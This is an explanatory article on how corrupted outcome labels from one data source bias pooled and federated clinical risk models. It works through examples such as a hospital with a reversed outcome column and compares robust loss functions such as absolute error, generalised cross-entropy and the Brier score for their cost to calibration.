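# Training risk models when one data source has corrupted outcome labels: robust losses, median-based aggregation and what they cost

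## Risk models, outcome labels and data from several sources

A risk model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a person or an item and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death within thirty days of surgery, a malignant tumour or default on a loan. Doctors use risk models to decide whom to test or treat, and lenders use them to decide whom to lend to. Developers fit a model to past records. Each record holds inputs, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses, and an outcome label, which is the recorded answer to whether the outcome happened (1 for yes, 0 for no).

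A single hospital or firm often has too few records to train a risk model, so developers combine records from several sources, such as hospitals, registries and insurers. Training relies on outcome labels, which are only what someone recorded as having happened. When one source's labels are wrong, the errors affect the shared model's predictions, including those for patients at hospitals whose own labels were correct.

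### From inputs to a probability

For yes-or-no outcomes the usual starting point is logistic regression, according to Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*. The model multiplies each input by a number called its coefficient, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the intercept. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An invented model of death after surgery might read:

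log-odds of death = −3 + 0.5 × (decades of age above 60) + 1.0 × (1 for an emergency, 0 for a planned operation)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds to a probability. A 60-year-old with a planned operation has log-odds of −3, which is a risk of 4.7%. An 80-year-old emergency patient has log-odds of −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, a risk of 27%. The coefficient of 1.0 for emergencies is a log-odds ratio, the difference in log-odds between emergency and planned patients of the same age. The odds of death for emergency patients are therefore e, or about 2.7, times those for planned patients of the same age.

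Fitting the model means choosing the intercept and coefficients, and the standard method is to minimize the total log loss over all records. The log loss for one record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. If the 60-year-old's label is 0, the loss is −ln(0.953), or 0.05. If the label is 1, the loss is −ln(0.047), or 3.05, about sixty times as much. The loss on a single record has no upper limit (for a recorded death with a predicted risk of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9), so a false label increases the loss most when the model assigned a high probability to the true label.

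Log loss is popular because its expected value is best when the model gives the correct probabilities, a property that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call properness in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If 40 of 100 similar patients die, the single prediction with the lowest average log loss is 40%. But the loss is calculated from the recorded labels, so if a clerk enters only 20 of the 40 deaths, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 20%.

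### Ranking people and getting the probabilities right

A good risk model has two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to people who have the outcome than to people who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome.

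A model can rank people correctly by risk and still predict the wrong risks. Suppose 100 people have a true risk of 10% and another 100 have a true risk of 30%, and 10 and 30 of them have the outcome. Model A predicts risks of 10% and 30% for the two groups, and model B predicts 40% and 80%. Both models rank the second group above the first, so they have the same AUC. The 40 cases and 160 non-cases form 6,400 pairs. The case has the higher predicted risk in 2,700 pairs and the same predicted risk in 3,000, so the AUC is 0.66, counting ties as half. But model B predicts 120 outcomes when only 40 occurred.

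Real models can also rank patients well but misestimate their risks. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women Van Calster and colleagues used as a worked example, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. They point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but steer even women at extreme risk away from advanced surgery.

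Poor calibration also changes who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2. Measuring AUC alone can therefore miss most of the damage from bad labels.

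### Where outcome labels come from

Electronic health records exist for medical record keeping, scheduling and billing (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022, *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*). Researchers usually take outcome labels from the diagnosis codes in these records. A code is fairly good evidence that a patient has a disease, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that the patient doesn't. Coding standards differ between specialties, and some doctors enter a code for a disease they only want to rule out. "Upcoding", entering a wrong diagnosis because it pays better, is at least a theoretical concern. Insurance claims use the same kind of codes, shaped by reimbursement rules.

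Registries, which collect records on a disease or procedure, are cheap, large and representative, but Efthimiou and colleagues warn that their outcome data can be inadequate and the timing of measurements uneven. The most accurate labels usually come from chart review, in which trained clinicians read the full record and apply written criteria, but this is slow. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023), physicians reviewed 10,334 hospital stays at ten German hospitals, which took from July 2019 to October 2021. Agreement between reviewers was very good but not perfect (0.89 for severe sepsis, on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and about 3% of charts held too little information to decide.

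### How one source's labels go wrong

Two flip rates describe most label errors. The first, a, is the share of true 0s that a source records as 1, and the second, b, is the share of true 1s that it records as 0. Epidemiologists report the same information as specificity (1 − a) and sensitivity (1 − b).

When labels flip at random, a and b are equal and every record has the same chance of a wrong label. Typing slips can work this way, and *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening test with a fixed failure rate. Random flips can do harm even though they look like the mildest kind of error. If 5% of patients have the outcome and 5% of labels flip, half of the recorded cases are false.

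Errors in diagnosis codes are usually one-sided. In the German charts, only 34.4% of patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection with failing organs, had the matching code, while 99.8% of patients without it correctly lacked the code. So b was about 66% and a about 0.2%. The miss rate also varied by source. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that some hospitals coded 10.7% of their sepsis cases and others 58.5%. A looser rule, which counts any patient with both an infection code and an organ-failure code, missed fewer cases but produced more false alarms. It caught 72.7% of severe cases, but only 35% of the patients it flagged had severe sepsis.

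The misses are also spread unevenly across patients. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, went back to the same charts and found that the coded patients were sicker, with an average of 4.0 failing organ functions against 2.6 among the uncoded. Using a single pair of flip rates per hospital is therefore a simplification, because b also depends on the inputs. A plausible overall rate is also weak evidence that the labels are correct. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a label that catches 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. At a true prevalence of 25%, the recorded prevalence is also 25% because the missed and false cases are equal in number, but 30% of the people recorded as having the diagnosis don't have the condition.

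A reversed outcome column is a cruder error. If someone exports a file in which 1 means "alive at discharge" into a study in which 1 means death, every label from that source is wrong, so a and b are both 100%. This error has occurred in published research. Nagaraj and colleagues, like much of the literature on noisy labels, assume that each label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, and a reversed column violates that assumption. When one of ten hospitals has a reversed column, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones overall, but none of the correct ones come from that hospital. Its data have lost no information, and swapping the codes back makes them as good as any other hospital's.

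The last kind of error occurs when a source defines the outcome differently, so that every record is correct by the source's own definition. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (van Os, Kanning and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this with the records of 89,491 Dutch patients. The reference definition counted a first cardiovascular event if either a diagnosis code or a prescription for certain anti-clotting drugs appeared, and 7.5% of patients had one. With diagnosis codes alone, 3.4% did. A model trained on the narrower definition and tested against the reference had a concordance index (a measure similar to the AUC, for outcomes that unfold over time) of 0.66 instead of 0.67. Its predicted risks were systematically too low.

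### Corrupted or merely different

Here, a corrupted source is one whose labels are wrong often enough to mislead training, whether by accident or by intent. A source with accurate labels may look just as unusual, because hospitals differ in their patients, referral patterns and treatments. Statisticians call these real differences heterogeneity. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck 44% did, and the model's predicted risks there were too high overall and too extreme. They conclude that the model needed local updating and do not suggest that Innsbruck had mislabelled any patients.

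The training data alone may not show whether a source has corrupted labels or different patients. An unusual case rate can come from a specialist clinic or from false alarms, and an unusual link between inputs and outcome can come from a different kind of patient or from bad coding. Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, which used prostate cancer data from hospitals in several countries. They left out a Finnish dataset because it held only men under surveillance for low-risk cancer. Its data were sound but described a different population. They kept an American dataset, but a shared model predicted that hospital's patients better when trained without its records. The paper's explanation, "variations in data quality or other unmeasured factors", covers both possibilities. Checking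 the labels against patient charts could distinguish between them.

Whether a different definition of the outcome counts as corruption depends on what the model is for. A hospital that counts only the more aggressive prostate cancers has made no mistake, but it gives patients with milder cancers a 0, which is wrong for a model that should predict those cancers as well.

### Pooled and federated training

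The simplest way to use several sources is pooled training, in which the builders combine all records and fit one model by minimising the total log loss. Each record has equal weight, so a source has influence in proportion to its size. The model does not use a record's source unless somebody adds it as an input.

Privacy law and caution often keep records from leaving a hospital. Federated learning trains a shared model without moving them. In each round, a server sends the current coefficients to every source, each source updates them using its own records and sends them back, and the server combines the results. In the standard method, federated averaging, the server takes their mean, usually weighted by each source's number of records. In a one-round version, each source fits its own model completely and the server combines the finished coefficients.

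Pooled and federated training can perform similarly when the data are clean enough. Kazlouski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with eight coefficients and an intercept to the prostate data in a simulation of the federated set-up. The average AUC was 0.847 for pooled training and 0.842 for federated training. Models that each hospital trained on its own patients averaged 0.840, and at the largest hospitals they beat the federated model. The more important difference for label errors is that whoever holds a pooled table can inspect a suspicious record, while a federated server holds only coefficients. If one hospital's outcome column is reversed, the server receives only a set of coefficients that differ from the rest.

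Analysts can limit the effect of corrupted labels at the level of individual records or whole sources. A robust loss limits how much one badly fitting record can influence the model. Robust aggregation combines the sources' estimates or updates by a rule that limits the influence of any one source.

### Ten hospitals, one reversed column

In an artificial example, ten hospitals each supply records for 500 low-risk patients, whose true risk of death is 5%, and 500 high-risk patients, whose true risk is 40%. There is no heterogeneity between hospitals. The model has an intercept and one coefficient, for an input that is 0 for low-risk patients and 1 for high-risk patients. The true value of the coefficient is the log-odds ratio between the two groups. The odds of death are 40 to 60 in the high-risk group and 5 to 95 in the low-risk group, and the natural logarithm of the ratio of those odds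 is 2.54.

Nine hospitals record every death as 1 and every survival as 0. The tenth reverses these labels, which is enough to pull a model trained on the pooled data well away from 2.54.

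## Theory: what one corrupted source does to a pooled model

### The risk that the pooled records show

Take a group of patients with the same inputs and the same true risk p. A source with correct labels records the outcome for a share p of them. A corrupted source records it for only a share 1 − b of the patients who had the outcome, and also for a share a of the patients who did not. The risk in its records is therefore

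(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

This equation, with a logistic curve in place of p, is the starting point for Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*. To get from one source to the pool, let w be the share of the group's records that comes from the corrupted source. The frequency in the pooled records is then

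q = (1 − w)p + w[a + (1 − a − b)p] = p + w(a − (a + b)p)

The average log loss is lowest at the recorded frequency q, so a model flexible enough to give this group its own prediction will predict q instead of p. Collecting more records in the same proportions doesn't help, because q depends on w, not on the number of records.

The formula is equivalent to q = wa + (1 − wa − wb)p, the equation for a single source with flip rates wa and wb. If w is the same for every group of patients, a pool with one corrupted source has the same expected frequencies as a single dataset with these lower flip rates throughout. Theorems about noisy labels in a single dataset then apply to the pool.

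In the ten-hospital example, the reversed column means a = b = 1, and w is 0.1, so q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The recorded death rate rises from 5% to 14% for low-risk patients and from 40% to 42% for high-risk patients. Direct counting also gives 14%, since nine hospitals record 225 deaths among 4,500 low-risk patients and the tenth records its 475 low-risk survivors as deaths, for a total of 700 in 5,000. The odds ratio between the groups falls from 12.7 to 4.4 and the coefficient from 2.54 to 1.49. Across all 10,000 patients, the model predicts 2,800 deaths when 2,250 occurred. The standard error of the 14% is only about half a percentage point, so the estimate would look precise despite being nine points too high.

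The damage grows quickly with the corrupted hospital's share. If that hospital supplied 30% of the records, the two groups would appear to have risks of 32% and 46%, and the odds ratio would be 1.8.

### When the ranking survives

Each extra percentage point of true risk adds 1 − w(a + b) points to q. As long as w(a + b) is below 1, the pooled frequencies rank patients correctly by true risk. In the ten hospitals w(a + b) is 0.2. A source whose labels are better than guesswork has a + b below 1, so it can't reverse the ranking, however large it is. A source with reversed labels has a + b = 2 and reverses the ranking once it supplies more than half the records. At exactly half, every group has a pooled risk of 50%. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove more generally that the recorded risk in a single dataset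 is a strictly increasing function of the true risk, provided that errors do not depend on the inputs and the labels keep some signal.

Under the same conditions, bad labels cannot make an unrelated factor look like a risk factor, because two groups with equal p have equal q. Goldstein and colleagues likewise note that a treatment with no effect still shows a relative risk of 1. They also warn that a relative risk of 1 in the recorded data does not prove that the treatment has no effect.

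These results hold only if w is the same for all patients, but it can vary because hospitals specialise. Suppose a few of the low-risk patients have a rare condition that doesn't change their risk of death, and the model has an input for it. If half of these patients go to the reversed hospital, their w is 0.5, so their 5% risk appears as 50%, above the 42% of the high-risk patients. The model gives this harmless condition an odds ratio of about 6. It ranks patients with the condition above the high-risk group whenever the reversed hospital treats more than 41% of those with the condition.

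*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), covers this case, because the reversed hospital's share of a patient group is the group's flip rate in the pool. They show that if a group has flip rate f for both labels, a true risk above t corresponds to a recorded risk above t + f(1 − 2t). At t = 50% the second term is zero, so decisions at that cut-off stay correct as long as f is below one half. At any other cut-off, including the many treatment thresholds in medicine that are far below 50%, the right threshold on the recorded risk depends on f. For a doctor who treats above a true risk of 20%, the matching recorded risk is 26% for patients with f = 10% and 41% for patients with f = 35%, so no single threshold works for both groups.

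Flip rates can also vary with the patient. Menon and colleagues find that this can destroy the ranking in general, but that the ranking is preserved under two conditions. Errors must be most common for patients with a risk near 50% and become rarer towards 0% and 100%, and the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate must not rise with risk. This plausibly describes human annotators, who find borderline cases hardest. In the German hospitals, however, sepsis coding missed cases mainly among the less sick. If sicker patients also have a higher predicted risk, b falls as p rises. The recorded risk a + (1 − a − b)p then still rises with p (for a fixed a), so the ranking is preserved, with wider gaps between groups.

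Misses concentrated among high-risk patients are more dangerous, but even if a small source misses every case in a group, it lowers the group's pooled risk by at most a fraction w. At w = 0.1, misses can reverse the ranking of two groups only if the lower true risk is at least 90% of the higher one.

*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that many researchers ignore this complication and treat sensitivity and specificity as constant. This assumption can make estimates worse. *Misclassification in binary choice models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2017) derived the bias for errors that depend on the inputs and found that it usually shrinks the estimated effects. In the paper's application, wrongly restricting the link between errors and inputs increased the bias of every estimator examined.

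### False alarms and misses

For a rare outcome, a small false-alarm rate distorts the pooled risk more than a large miss rate does. For example, if the true risk is 1% and a corrupted source supplies a tenth of the records, wrongly recording the outcome for 2% of that source's patients who did not have it raises the pooled risk to about 1.2%, a fifth too high. If the source instead misses 20% of its true cases, the pooled risk falls to 0.98%, one fiftieth too low.

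At a risk of 1%, a false alarm can happen to any of the 99 patients in 100 without the outcome, but a miss can happen only to the one patient with it. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% therefore changes the average about as much as a miss rate of 20%. The two errors cancel when a(1 − p) = bp, where a is the false-alarm rate, b is the miss rate and p is the true risk. In the example label from Goldstein and colleagues, they cancel at a true prevalence of 25%. If only 10% of people have the disease, misses subtract 3 percentage points and false alarms add 9, so the recorded prevalence is 16%.

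False alarms also distort comparisons between patients more than misses do. When a = 0, q = (1 − wb)p, so misses lower every group's risk by the same fraction and leave the ratio between any two risks unchanged. Goldstein and colleagues likewise state that relative risks are nearly unbiased when specificity is nearly perfect, whatever the sensitivity. False alarms add nearly the same number of percentage points to every low-risk group, which compresses the ratios. At a source with a = 2%, true risks of 1% and 10% appear as 3.0% and 11.8%, so the tenfold difference shrinks to fourfold.

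Diagnosis codes tend to miss cases rather than add false ones, which is the less harmful error. If a hospital with the average flip rates of the German sepsis codes (b about 66%, a about 0.2%) supplied a tenth of the records, the pooled model would estimate a true risk of 1% as 0.95%. A looser definition that catches more cases could therefore make the pooled model worse if it also raised the false-positive rate by a percentage point or two.

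### Why a logistic curve no longer fits

The ten-hospital model has only two groups of patients, so its two parameters can match any two pooled risks exactly. Real models have continuous inputs or many combinations of inputs, so the shape of the curve matters. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, but the pooled risk runs only from wa to 1 − wb, because some patients with no true risk are recorded as 1 and some certain cases as 0. With one reversed hospital in ten, the limits are 10% and 90%. Menon and colleagues describe the result as a scaled and shifted logistic curve, and an ordinary logistic regression cannot reproduce it with any intercept and coefficients.

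In an example with three equally large groups of patients, the true odds of death are 1 to 100, 1 to 10 and 1 to 1, which correspond to risks of 1.0%, 9.1% and 50%. The true coefficient is therefore 2.30 per step between groups. Every hospital has the same mix of patients, but one in ten has reversed outcome labels. Pooling the data gives risks of 10.8%, 17.3% and 50%, with log-odds steps of 0.55 and 1.57. A logistic regression with one coefficient must use the same value for both steps. Minimizing log loss gives a coefficient of 1.15, half the true value, and predicted risks of 8.3%, 22.3% and 47.5%. For the middle group, the predicted 22.3% is further from the true 9.1% than the pooled 17.3% is.

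How much a coefficient shrinks depends on the patients' risk. For a small change in an input, the fraction of the true log-odds effect that remains in the pooled data is

[1 − w(a + b)] × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The table gives this fraction for a corrupted source with a tenth of the records.

| True risk | Reversed labels | 2% false alarms, no misses | 20% misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
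| 1% | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Among patients with a 1% risk, the hospital's reversed labels remove 92% of the effect of every input, even though 90% of all labels are correct. Reversed labels therefore damage a model of a rare outcome much more than a model of a common one.

In 1999, the statistician John Neuhaus studied how misclassified binary outcomes bias estimates and reduce their precision, and later work has confirmed that the bias is usually towards zero. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that this bias may be severe for logistic coefficients when misclassification is ignored. The simulations in *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors*, a veterinary study, used a true odds ratio of 5 and two sets of epidemiological units that could differ in how well they detected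 disease. The lower the detection rate, the more logistic regression underestimated the odds ratio. But if one set detected at least 75% of cases, the underestimate stayed within 20% even when the other set detected only about 25%.

Differences in risk shrink by a simpler rule than differences in log-odds. According to an abstract of an earlier version of Meyer and Mittag's *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) showed that if errors are unrelated to the inputs, an input's effect on the probability shrinks in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification rates. In the ten-hospital pool the sum is 0.2, so the gap between the two groups falls by a fifth, from 35 percentage points to 28.

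The guarantee about ranking applies to the pooled frequencies, so it is weaker for a model whose curve fits them poorly. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove how badly a restricted model can do with losses of the same family as log loss. They construct data in which one linear rule classifies patients as well as any rule could, but the linear rule with the lowest loss has coefficients almost at right angles to the best ones. This is a worst case built for the proof, and it doesn't show that a reversed hospital would have this effect. Their remedy is to take a majority vote over several independent labels for each record. Hospitals seldom have such labels, and repeated exports from a reversed column would all contain the same errors.

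A developer may not notice the bad fit. Between risks of 10% and 90%, a logistic curve is almost a straight line, so a compressed version of it looks like another logistic curve with smaller coefficients. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that flip rates are then very hard to estimate from the noisy data alone, unless the sample includes enough patients outside that range. Menon and colleagues show that if some patients have a risk near 0 and others near 1, the flip rates can be estimated from the lowest and highest recorded risks. A developer could then use those rates to correct the loss. This requires a flexible model, because the predictions of a plain logistic regression can approach 0 and 1 regardless of the labels.

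### Which performance measures are immune

Menon and colleagues prove that the model with the best AUC on corrupted labels also has the best AUC on correct ones. The same holds for the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates among cases and non-cases. Their result allows the flip rate to differ between true 0s and true 1s, but it must be the same for all patients with the same true label. They also show that the balanced error is essentially the only measure of yes-or-no classification for which a developer can find the best cut-off without knowing anything about the label errors.

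The measured value still changes. Let α be the share of recorded 1s that are really 0s, and β the share of recorded 0s that are really 1s. Then

recorded AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

In the ten-hospital pool, 775 of the 2,800 recorded deaths are false and 225 of the 7,200 recorded survivals are false, so α is 0.277 and β is 0.031. The model's AUC is 0.75 against the true labels and 0.67 against the recorded ones. A developer who tested the pooled model on pooled records would think it ranked patients worse than it does. Under the formula, the distance between each model's AUC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the best-ranking model still has the highest AUC.

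Menon and colleagues tested the claim by flipping training labels at random, 100 times for each setting, and measuring performance on correct labels. In a dataset of spam and ordinary e-mail, the AUC fell from 0.975 without flips to 0.951 with 20% of the 1s and 40% of the 0s flipped. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.991 to 0.988. These small losses fit their theory, under which the ranking is right with unlimited data but noisier labels require more records. They used a small neural network that could represent the scaled and shifted curve, so the results do not show that a plain logistic regression would do as well.

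Calibration is not protected in this way. On corrupted test data, log loss and every other proper loss give a better score to a model that predicts q than to one that predicts p. Accuracy at a 50% cut-off holds up when a and b are equal, but one-sided errors reduce it. Nagaraj and colleagues flipped only 1s to 0s in five clinical datasets and trained logistic regressions that ignored the flips. In the mortality data, the models misclassified 19.5% of patients when 5% of the 1s were wrong, 23.2% when 20% were wrong and 33.2% when 40% were wrong. The rise is steep because, by the formula, the recorded risk at b = 40% is 0.6p, which exceeds 50% only for patients whose true risk is above 83%. If one hospital in ten misses half its cases, wb is 5%, which corresponds to the mildest of these settings.

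### Adding the source as an input

A simple remedy is to add an input that is 1 for records from the suspect hospital and 0 for all others. This gives that hospital its own intercept, while all hospitals share the other coefficients. It works if the label errors multiply the odds of the outcome by about the same factor for every patient, because the new intercept can then account for them.

When a hospital misses cases of a rare outcome, almost the whole error is a shift in the intercept. If it misses 66% of cases, patients with true risks of 1% and 10% appear to have risks of 0.34% and 3.4%, and the odds ratio between them falls only from 11.0 to 10.3. A false-alarm rate of 2% would instead reduce the odds ratio to 4.4, and adjusting the intercept cannot correct that.

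A separate intercept helps only partly when a hospital's labels are reversed. The tenth hospital records deaths for 95% of its low-risk patients and 60% of its high-risk patients, so its own coefficient is −2.54, compared with +2.54 at the other nine. The fit with a separate intercept gives a shared coefficient of 1.82, which is better than the 1.49 from plain pooling but still well below the true 2.54. At the nine accurate hospitals, the model predicts 8.5% for low-risk patients and 36.5% for high-risk patients. These average 22.5%, which is correct, whereas the plain pooling predictions averaged 28%. At the tenth hospital, the predictions are 63.5% and 91.5%, because the separate intercept fits the false base rate.

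The extra input is more useful for patients with the rare condition, half of whom go to the reversed hospital. If they are too few to affect the other coefficients, their predicted risk at the accurate hospitals falls from 50% to 19%. That is still almost four times the true 5%, but it is again lower than the high-risk group's predicted risk.

The developer must also decide which intercept to use for new patients. If a hospital misses two thirds of its cases, a model with that hospital's own intercept will predict about a third of patients' true risk. Using the intercept from the accurate hospitals would correct this. But if the hospital's base rate is low because its patients are healthier, not because it misses cases, its own intercept is the right one.

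Giving every hospital its own coefficients as well as its own intercept would stop the reversed labels from affecting the other nine. In the example, nine coefficients would be near 2.54 and one near −2.54, making the reversal easy to see. But this amounts to fitting ten separate models, each on a tenth of the data, so it loses the precision that pooling was meant to provide unless the developer then combines the ten sets of coefficients, for instance by averaging them or taking medians.

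## Theory: robust losses and outlier-aware estimators

A developer who wants a single pooled model can leave the records as they are and change the loss function so that a badly fitting record has less influence. Log loss has no upper limit. A patient with a predicted risk of 1% adds 4.6 to the total loss if they have the outcome and 0.01 if they do not.

A record's effect on the coefficients depends on the slope of the loss, not its size. In logistic regression, each record pulls its patient's predicted log-odds with a strength equal to the difference between the label and the predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 1%, a recorded event pulls up with strength 0.99 and a non-event pulls down with strength 0.01. In a group of 100 similar patients with one event, these pulls cancel at exactly 1%, which is why log loss leads to correct probabilities. If a clerk mistakenly records an event in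 another patient, they cancel at 2%. The strength never exceeds 1, but the pull on a coefficient is this strength multiplied by the input, so a wrong label does the most harm when the patient also has an extreme input.

### Symmetric losses

A loss l(f, y) compares a prediction f with a label y. It is symmetric if

l(f, 1) + l(f, 0) = C

for every prediction, where C is a constant. Suppose that every label flips with the same probability ρ. The expected loss on a record with true label y is then

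(1 − ρ) l(f, y) + ρ l(f, 1 − y) = (1 − 2ρ) l(f, y) + ρC

With a symmetric loss, uniform flips multiply the expected loss by a fixed factor and add a constant. As long as the flip rate ρ is below one half, the same model therefore has the lowest expected loss on both the flipped and the true labels, for any kind of model. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) credit this result to Manwani and Sastry and add the converse that only symmetric losses always rank any two models in the same order after uniform flips. Manwani and Sastry's result covers the ten-hospital pool, which has a uniform flip rate of 10%.

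Absolute error is the simplest example. It equals 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded label, so the losses for the two labels always add to 1. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry extended the theory to outcomes with more than two categories in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and showed that absolute error meets their conditions there too.

Log loss is not symmetric, and in the worst case, uniform label flips at any rate above zero leave a linear model trained with it classifying no better than chance. Long and Servedio proved this in 2010 for a large family of convex losses that includes log loss, using artificial datasets in which a linear rule separates the true labels perfectly. (A convex loss has no false minima where fitting can get stuck.) Van Rooyen and colleagues show two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to use a model flexible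 enough to match every recorded risk. Such a model still classifies correctly, because uniform flips never move a risk across 50%, but it needs more records. The second is to use a symmetric loss. A symmetric loss that never falls below zero cannot be convex, so fitting may stop at a poor solution. Their "unhinged" loss can be both convex and symmetric because it falls without limit as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label.

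Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) extended the guarantee to ranking in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. It then holds even if true 0s and true 1s are flipped at different rates, provided that the developer trains the model on pairs of one recorded case and one recorded non-case. In one experiment, 35% of the recorded 1s were really 0s and 45% of the recorded 0s were really 1s. On e-mail data, a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.91 with the unhinged loss and 0.79 with log loss. A loss that was bounded but not symmetric reached only 0.80, so bounding the loss was not enough. With clean labels, the losses performed about equally well. However, the unhinged loss did badly at classification in larger networks for images.

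### What symmetry costs a risk model

For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the expected absolute error of a prediction f is

0.3(1 − f) + 0.7f = 0.3 + 0.4f

This is lowest at f = 0. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, for every symmetric loss that leads to correct yes-or-no decisions, the best prediction likewise depends only on whether the true risk is above or below 50%. In the ten-hospital example, the true risks are 5% and 40%, so a model trained with absolute error would predict no deaths even with perfect labels, although 2,250 of the 10,000 patients died.

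*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that any loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. The symmetric part of log loss is the unhinged loss, which is linear in the log-odds. The symmetric part of squared error is equivalent to absolute error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the other part of squared error is lowest at a prediction of 50%, which keeps predictions from going to 0 or 1. Removing that part makes the loss robust to uniform label flips but destroys calibration. The paper's new losses did well in image classification, where only the chosen category counts.

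### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, looked for a compromise, because absolute error trains neural networks poorly. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, a network trained with absolute error never exceeded 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. With log loss it reached 39.9% after seven. Their generalised cross-entropy is

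(1 − g^q) / q

where g is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the formula gives absolute error, and as q approaches 0 it approaches log loss. The loss can never exceed 1/q.

Compared with log loss, this loss multiplies each record's pull by g^q. At q = 0.7, one of the values in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, an event in a patient with a predicted risk of 1% keeps only 4% of its pull, while a non-event keeps 99%. The event now pulls four times as hard as the non-event instead of 99 times, so the predicted risk settles too low. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

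predicted odds = (true odds)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33. A true risk of 40% becomes 20.6%, 30% becomes 5.6% and 5% becomes 0.0055%. The patients are still ranked correctly, but the risk estimates can't be used as they stand.

A developer can undo this distortion exactly by multiplying the predicted log-odds by 1 − q. This correction requires q below 1 and a model that can represent the inflated log-odds. Logistic regression can, since its coefficients become 3.33 times as large. The correction fails if the developer stops training early or penalises large coefficients, both common with neural networks. The usual alternative, fitting a recalibration curve to observed outcomes, needs correct labels. A curve fitted to the corrupted pool will match the predictions to the false frequencies.

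Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version, in which a record has no influence while the model gives its recorded label a probability below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.5 for their images. In a risk model, that threshold would discard every event in a patient with a predicted risk below 50%.

### Bounded losses that stay correct on clean data

The Brier score is the squared difference between label and predicted risk. It never exceeds 1, so an event at a predicted risk of 1% has a loss of 0.98 instead of 4.6 under log loss. It is also proper, so at a true risk of 30%, the expected score 0.3(1 − f)² + 0.7f² is lowest when the predicted risk f is 0.3. A record's pull is its pull under log loss multiplied by 2f(1 − f), which is the same for events and non-events. At a predicted risk of 1%, all records lose 98% of their pull, but an event still pulls 99 times as hard as a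 non-event.

A proper loss, which gives correct probabilities on clean data, must let an event pull a predicted risk of 1% up 99 times as hard as a non-event pulls it down. At a true risk of 1% there are 99 non-events for each event, so the pulls cancel only at that ratio. A proper loss can therefore reduce the influence of all patients with a predicted risk of 1%, but it cannot reduce the influence of only those with the surprising label, an event.

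Ghosh and Basu's *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) describes a family of robust logistic regressions based on the density power divergence, which measures the distance between the model and the data and has a setting α. The method multiplies each record's pull by g^α, then subtracts a correction term that restores the ratio. The loss becomes log loss as α approaches 0 and the Brier score at α = 1. In samples of 50 and 100 clean records, a small α caused almost no loss of efficiency, meaning precision on clean data relative to the best available estimator.

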